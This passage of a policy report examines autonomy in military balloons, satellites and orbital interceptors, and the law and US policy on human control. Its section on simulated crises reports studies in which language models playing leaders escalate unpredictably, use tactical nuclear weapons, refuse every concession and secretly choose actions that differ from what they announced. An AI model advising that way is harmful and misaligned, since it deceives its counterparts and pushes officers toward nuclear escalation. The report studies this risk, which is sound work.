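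Experience so far suggests that damage to warning systems does not automatically lead to nuclear war. In May 2024, a Ukrainian drone damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. American officials expressed concern to Ukraine, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. It still had other radars and its satellites, and its leaders knew that Ukraine could not follow the strike with a nuclear attack. An American attack on several warning satellites at once would look much more threatening.

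Larger satellite networks reduce the danger that an attack will leave a country without missile warning. Losing three warning satellites would halve the coverage of a country that has six, but would have little effect on one that has 100 in low orbit. But if the network also serves conventional forces, as the Space Development Agency's will, an enemy has more reasons to attack it.

Balloons could help keep support for a regional war separate from nuclear warning. If they took over some of the surveillance and communications, an enemy could attack those services without touching a nuclear warning satellite. Balloons that rely on Starlink would still draw attacks on satellites, though.

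### Missile defence and a rival's deterrent

A nuclear power deters attack by being able to retaliate after suffering one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on the risk of nuclear war depends fundamentally on this second-strike capability. Missile defence can weaken that capability, because interceptors are most effective against the few missiles that survive a first attack.

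Suppose a country has 100 long-range missiles and its rival can intercept ten. If the country fires all 100 at once, 90 get through. If the rival strikes first and destroys 90 percent of them, its defence can stop the remaining ten. A defence that can stop only a small part of a full attack could therefore make a first strike look much more attractive. To be sure that ten would get through after such a strike, the country would need 200 missiles.

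These figures favour the attacker, who could not count on destroying 90% of a force that included submarines and mobile launchers, or on intercepting every surviving missile. But even an imperfect defence can cause this fear, because military planners tend to assume that an enemy's weapons will work better than expected and their own worse.

Supporters argue that a limited missile defence prevents wars. A president who believed that interceptors could stop two or three North Korean missiles would feel less pressure to bomb the launch sites in a crisis. Interceptors could also destroy a missile launched by accident. General Guetlein said in September 2026 that Golden Dome's priority was "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is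 a surprise strike on a country's leaders. If leaders expect to survive one, they have less reason to launch on a first warning or to delegate the decision to use nuclear weapons.

That aim is narrower than the president's order of January 2025, which called for defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. But it does not settle Russian and Chinese worries, because Guetlein plans a second stage by 2035, and interceptors that can reach a North Korean missile also pass over Russia and China.

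In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, both governments called the programme deeply destabilising and said it amounted to rejecting the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Later that month a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said it would turn space into a battlefield and start an arms race there, and urged Washington to abandon it.

Russian officials have varied their tone. On the day Mao spoke, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called Golden Dome a sovereign matter for the United States and suggested that it could lead to new arms control talks. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep observing the limits of the New START nuclear treaty for a year after it expired in February 2026, if the United States did the same. He warned that American preparations to put interceptors in orbit could undo the offer.

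Governments have reasons to exaggerate such fears, because protests are easy to make and may divide a rival's allies. China's position is also harder to defend because its Shiyan-33 satellite reportedly fired an interceptor of its own in October 2026.

The weapons Russia and China build are better evidence of how they respond to American missile defences. In 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo, both meant to avoid American interceptors, as a response to the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that limited missile defences. China is also expanding its nuclear forces, though its leaders have other motives, including deterring the United States in a war over Taiwan. The FPRI report predicts that orbital interceptors will encourage more such responses.

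The interceptors could also raise the risk of escalation before anyone launches a missile. A country planning a nuclear attack, or fearing one, would want to destroy some of them first. Their owner would then have to decide within minutes whether the loss of a few satellites meant that missiles were coming.

### Language models in simulated crises

In several recent studies, large language models, the technology behind chatbots, played national leaders or advised them. These studies are not evidence about satellite control software, because a program that moves a satellite out of danger compares measured distances and speeds with limits set by engineers. It doesn't read an account of a crisis or choose between a threat and a concession.

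The studies are relevant to a different part of command, the advice officers receive, because armed forces already use language models to search intelligence and suggest targets. An officer who asks such a model how to interpret a balloon swarm, or how to respond to it, may get advice with a bias that nobody has measured.

In an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of invented countries. The research institute Stanford HAI reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one trained without human feedback. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario.

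Payne's more elaborate study, published in February 2026, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents could replace a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

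| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times through an accident |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

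GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. If advisory software behaves similarly, it could seem cautious in a slow exercise but give aggressive advice when an officer has three minutes to decide. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The percentages also come from only 14 appearances by each model, and newer models have since replaced all three models in the study.

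Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and only the side that had the accident knew the action was unintentional. The same problem could arise if a balloon's link failed over a border, or if a software fault made a satellite drift too close to another.

Reports of this study often cite a figure of 95%, but they use it to measure different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives it as the share of games with nuclear threats. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, also give it as the share in which tactical nuclear weapons were used. Far fewer games ended in all-out war. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise notes that nuclear use in simulations is usually limited and aimed at military targets.

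The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found less aggression. It gave eight models thousands of multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises involving a nuclear-armed state, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers.

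The same model often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in a new order, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. An officer who asked once would not know whether the model would give the same advice if asked again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

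The language of a question can affect whether a model recommends escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which nine models each made one decision at the same point in the same crisis, and only the language varied. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

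Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie suspect the training data is the cause, since strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about backing down. They also argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people behave in a crisis.

League and Dawson (2026) suggest in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the design of the game may be responsible for the escalation. In their first two set-ups, models playing two nuclear powers chose their own aims and found ways to avoid war. When the researchers told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they cannot yet say what made their results differ from Payne's.

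If they are right, the instructions a headquarters gives its software may matter as much as the choice of model. An officer could ask the software for the best way to stop a balloon swarm, or to find out whether it is armed. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs with a single model would be enough to test whether such goals cause the escalation.

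## What law and policy require of human control

Governments could reduce some of the risk of escalation by agreeing where armed machines may go and what they may attack. Existing treaties set some of these limits, but none requires a person to approve each shot. Rules about autonomy come mostly from national policies, of which the best-documented is that of the United States.

### Airspace and orbit

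Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, every state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its land and its territorial sea, which reaches up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast. A foreign military aircraft or balloon needs permission to enter. International aviation rules also require permission for civilian unmanned balloons to cross a border, except light weather balloons. China said in 2023 that its balloon had blown off course, which could at most excuse the entry, because even a civilian airship of that size needed permission.

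Satellites do not need permission to fly over a country. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves space free for all states to use and forbids them from claiming any part of it. The United States, China, Russia and more than 100 other states have joined the treaty.

No treaty fixes the height at which airspace ends. Many experts use 100 km, the United States has awarded astronaut badges for flights above 50 miles (80 km), and a UN committee has discussed the question since the 1960s without agreement. The lack of an agreed boundary hardly matters for a balloon at 20 km or a satellite at 500 km, because the usual proposals fall between those heights.

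An orbital interceptor might cross the disputed zone, since it may have to descend below 100 km over the launching country to destroy a missile early in its flight. The boundary would matter little in that case, because destroying another state's missile is a use of force at any height. The United States would have to justify the shot as self-defence, which the UN Charter allows against an armed attack. If the missile turned out to be a research rocket, there would have been no attack to defend against, whether an officer or software had decided to fire.

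A balloon may fly freely over the sea more than 22 km from the coast, and from an altitude of 20 km it can observe areas far inland. But a drone released from that balloon needs a legal justification as soon as it glides into another country's airspace, even before it attacks anything.

### What the Outer Space Treaty allows

The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It does not forbid conventional weapons there, so an orbiting interceptor that destroys a missile by ramming it is legal, but one with a nuclear warhead would not be. Long-range nuclear missiles are outside the ban because they pass through space without entering orbit.

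The stricter Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and Russia from developing, testing or deploying missile defences in space, but it lapsed when the United States withdrew in 2002. Neither treaty covers drones dropped from balloons.

States must also consult other states before carrying out space activities that could cause harmful interference. They have seldom, if ever, formally used this procedure, and it gives no one the right to stop a satellite like Cosmos 2612 from approaching.

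The Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its private operators in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. The United States is therefore responsible to other governments for SpaceX's satellites. The treaty gives no country a right to uninterrupted service, so it does not settle the dispute over Ukraine's Starshield terminals.

Under a related convention of 1972, the state that launches an object must pay for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris across northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. For damage to another satellite, the launching state pays only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault. Deciding who was at fault for a collision in orbit could be much harder if both satellites had manoeuvred automatically.

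No comparable treaty makes a government responsible for everything a private balloon company does. Under general international law, a state is responsible for a company's conduct mainly when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its control. A company flying balloons for an army would usually meet that condition.

### Rules for an attack

The laws of war apply to both a balloon-released drone and an orbital interceptor. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, obey the rule of proportionality, and take precautions to spare civilians. The fullest statement of these rules is Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977 to supplement the Geneva Conventions. China and Russia have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts many of the same duties as binding customary law.

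The duty to take precautions is the most directly relevant to autonomy. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. Under the protocol, they must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

A drone that glides for an hour gives its operators time to check the target again. If they launch it without a working link, they give up the ability to cancel the attack. Lawyers can disagree about whether that breaks the rule requiring feasible precautions, because what is feasible depends on the circumstances, and an enemy may be jamming every link. Launching without a link is easier to justify against a fixed radar in a desert than against a truck near a village.

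A nuclear missile in flight is a military target, and shooting at it usually endangers fewer civilians than letting it through. The legal difficulty is making sure, before firing an interceptor, that the rocket is not a satellite launcher or a crewed spacecraft. Because commanders would have only seconds during the flight, they would have to do most of the verification beforehand, for example by checking launch notices and narrowing the conditions for firing.

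### Who answers for a mistake

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including with autonomous weapons, and may owe compensation if an attack breaks the law. Holding a person criminally responsible is harder because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. A commander who releases a drone knowing that it cannot tell buses from missile launchers might be guilty. A commander who reasonably relied on good test results probably would not be guilty, even if the drone hit a bus.

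Military law also holds commanders responsible for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented. That rule applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, which software cannot do. Suing the manufacturer is often difficult too, because American courts can protect military contractors that built what the government ordered.

Critics call this an accountability gap. The Pentagon answers that the law binds people, so Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official likewise said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command.

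That answer identifies who had duties, but possibly none of those people failed in them badly enough to be punished. The Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado in 2003 had many causes, including the software's criteria and the crew's training. The more people contribute to such a mistake, the harder it is to show that any one of them was criminally at fault.

### Directive 3000.09

The directive requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Its text does not require a human in the loop, although the official who spoke to NOTUS claimed that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive.

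According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that it had left the standard vague on purpose because the right level of judgment varies with the setting. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the latest revision had missed a chance to clarify it. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw that revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

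Flexibility is useful because a rule that suits a slow drone could make missile defence impossible. But it means that human control depends mostly on the review process. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before the forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research.

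The reviewers check that the weapon will finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that lawyers have reviewed it. Before the weapon is fielded, the reviewers need evidence from realistic tests and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways.

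A substantial change in a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. If the Pentagon approved an autonomous drone for release from a low-flying aircraft, it might have to review the drone again before soldiers could drop it from a balloon at 18 km.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review. The following table applies its wording to some systems that armed forces use or plan.

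| System | Category under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon that only reports targets to a rocket battery | Unarmed platform, outside the directive | No |
| Balloon-released drone that attacks one radar an officer selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Balloon-released drone that searches an area for missile trucks | Autonomous | Yes |
| Satellite that automatically jams another satellite without physical force | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Probably not |
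| Interceptor that fires only at a missile an officer selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Interceptor that fires by itself while an officer can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Arguable |
| Interceptor that may fire after losing its link | Autonomous | Yes |

The arguable case depends on an exemption for "local defense" against sudden or massed attacks. It covers supervised weapons that protect installations with people in them, even if the weapon is somewhere else. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that an interceptor protecting an air base from orbit qualifies. But defending a whole country is hard to describe as local, and a city may not count as an installation. The exemption also assumes that the operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, which may be impossible in the boost phase.

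The directive exempts jamming and treats it as a lower-risk use of force than a drone that finds and attacks trucks, although a satellite that jams a foreign satellite by mistake could provoke the foreign satellite's owner. The jamming satellite would still need testing and a legal review.

The directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so the Army did not need fielding approval to release attack drones from balloons in the Morocco exercise, even if those drones chose their own targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define.

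The directive allows fully autonomous offensive weapons if the right officials approve them, but the approvals are not public. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't see how strictly it applies these rules. Just Security's conclusion that the United States does not currently authorise such weapons is therefore firmer than the text supports.

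### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump's memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive. It also ordered a review every year, which CSIS notes is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and are consistent with the memorandum's general policy.

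The White House wants agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. An interceptor that nobody can recall after launch is hard to call controllable under that definition, unless controlling the constellation as a whole is enough.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, arguing that a hurried revision could weaken testing and lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians (Gallego, 2026). Allies might then withdraw access to bases or airspace, and that possibility gives an enemy a reason to trick an American weapon into making such a mistake. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and whether the group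 developing them had staff working on civilian harm.

His concern about overflight applies to balloons because the Army's flights over Europe depend on consent. One drone that attacked the wrong target could end that consent, even for unarmed balloons. An orbital interceptor needs no overflight permission, though it may need ground stations in allied countries.

The letter is weaker as evidence of what the update would do. A press release from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) describes the update as an order to eliminate barriers to deployment. In the memorandum, that phrase appears in the general policy on adopting AI, while the paragraph about the directive stresses command authority. The update has to follow the general policy, but the memorandum does not direct the Pentagon to drop the reviews. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because the military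 wants reliable weapons. He thought Congress should write the central role of human decisions into law.

The deadline was 3 September. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article published that week, described the revision as still to come, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it since. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, and there is no public evidence that its requirements have changed.

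### The Senate defence bill

The directive is internal policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without Congress. The defense policy bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would put much of it into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill endorses autonomous weapons but would attach conditions to them.

The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to specify what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if the system failed. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses.

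A balloon-released drone could meet these conditions if it had a reliable link and saved its records before it destroyed itself. An interceptor constellation designed to keep firing after losing contact with national commanders would have more trouble, but it might comply if another officer could still supervise it. The provisions Liang describes do not specify how much time that officer must have to intervene, so a veto that nobody could use in time might satisfy the wording.

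The June text would also ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That ban would not affect conventional drones or interceptors that work by collision. It also would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

Testing may be the weak point. The bill relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but Liang reports that the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

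The House bill was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, though its committee wanted the directive to cover AI used for planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that human planners with different expertise check one another's work, while it is almost impossible to see how AI reached a decision. The House approach could cover the software behind an unarmed balloon, which the current directive does not.

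The Senate text would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. The command would train forces and write doctrine, but would use its weapons in operations through other combatant commands. If that provision becomes law, a regional commander would normally keep the authority to order an attack.

None of this is law yet. The conditions described here come from the June text, which negotiators were free to change. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December, based on its own bill and the one the House passed in July. The House published a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not resolved all their differences.

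### UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 the UN secretary-general called for a binding agreement by 2026. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that the talks had not met their main goals, partly because governments disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

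The expert group's task was to settle the elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. There is still no treaty. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result.

| Government or group | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Existing law is sufficient; prefers national policy and voluntary commitments |
| Russia | Existing law is sufficient; opposes a new treaty |
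| China | Supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines narrowly |
| More than 120 other states | Want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and limits the rest |

The United States supported UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in voting against one in committee. The resolution passed by 156 votes to five.

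China's proposal is weaker than it sounds because a weapon must have five characteristics to count as unacceptable. It must be lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, be impossible to stop once activated, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn to exceed human expectations. Neither an interceptor that an officer can abort nor a drone whose approval expires after ten minutes would fit that description.

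The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has proposed stricter rules. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area and duration, and supervision that lets someone intervene in time. The limit on targets would be hard to meet with a drone that hunts trucks, because many trucks are civilian. An interceptor aimed only at missiles fits that limit well, but a three-minute boost phase makes timely intervention much harder.

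Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the mine ban, and they are the countries most likely to put interceptors in orbit.

### Talks on weapons in space

In 2008, China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space, which they revised in 2014. It would ban orbital interceptors and probably orbital jammers, but not balloons or their drones. The United States objects that nobody could verify compliance and that the draft leaves out weapons launched at satellites from the ground.

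Russia has weakened its own case for such a treaty. In April 2024 it vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on states to honour the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. American officials had accused Russia of developing such a weapon. Russia denied this and said the resolution should have covered all weapons in space.

In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched missiles against satellites, and other governments followed. The promise does not cover interceptors in orbit or autonomy. A UN working group is due to meet until 2028 to discuss behaviour in space and possible binding rules, but it too needs consensus.

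### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from his office, set out a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

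The compact is still a proposal, so it does not govern the use of drones or interceptors. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, which gives Britain access to the governments that matter most for weapons in orbit. But the group's declarations are not legally binding, and the need for consensus would favour general wording.

A promise to keep humans in control could also mean very different things. A government might claim to have kept it if a general switched an interceptor constellation to automatic firing three days before a launch. To affect such a system, the compact would have to specify what the person in control must know and how long they must have to stop a shot.
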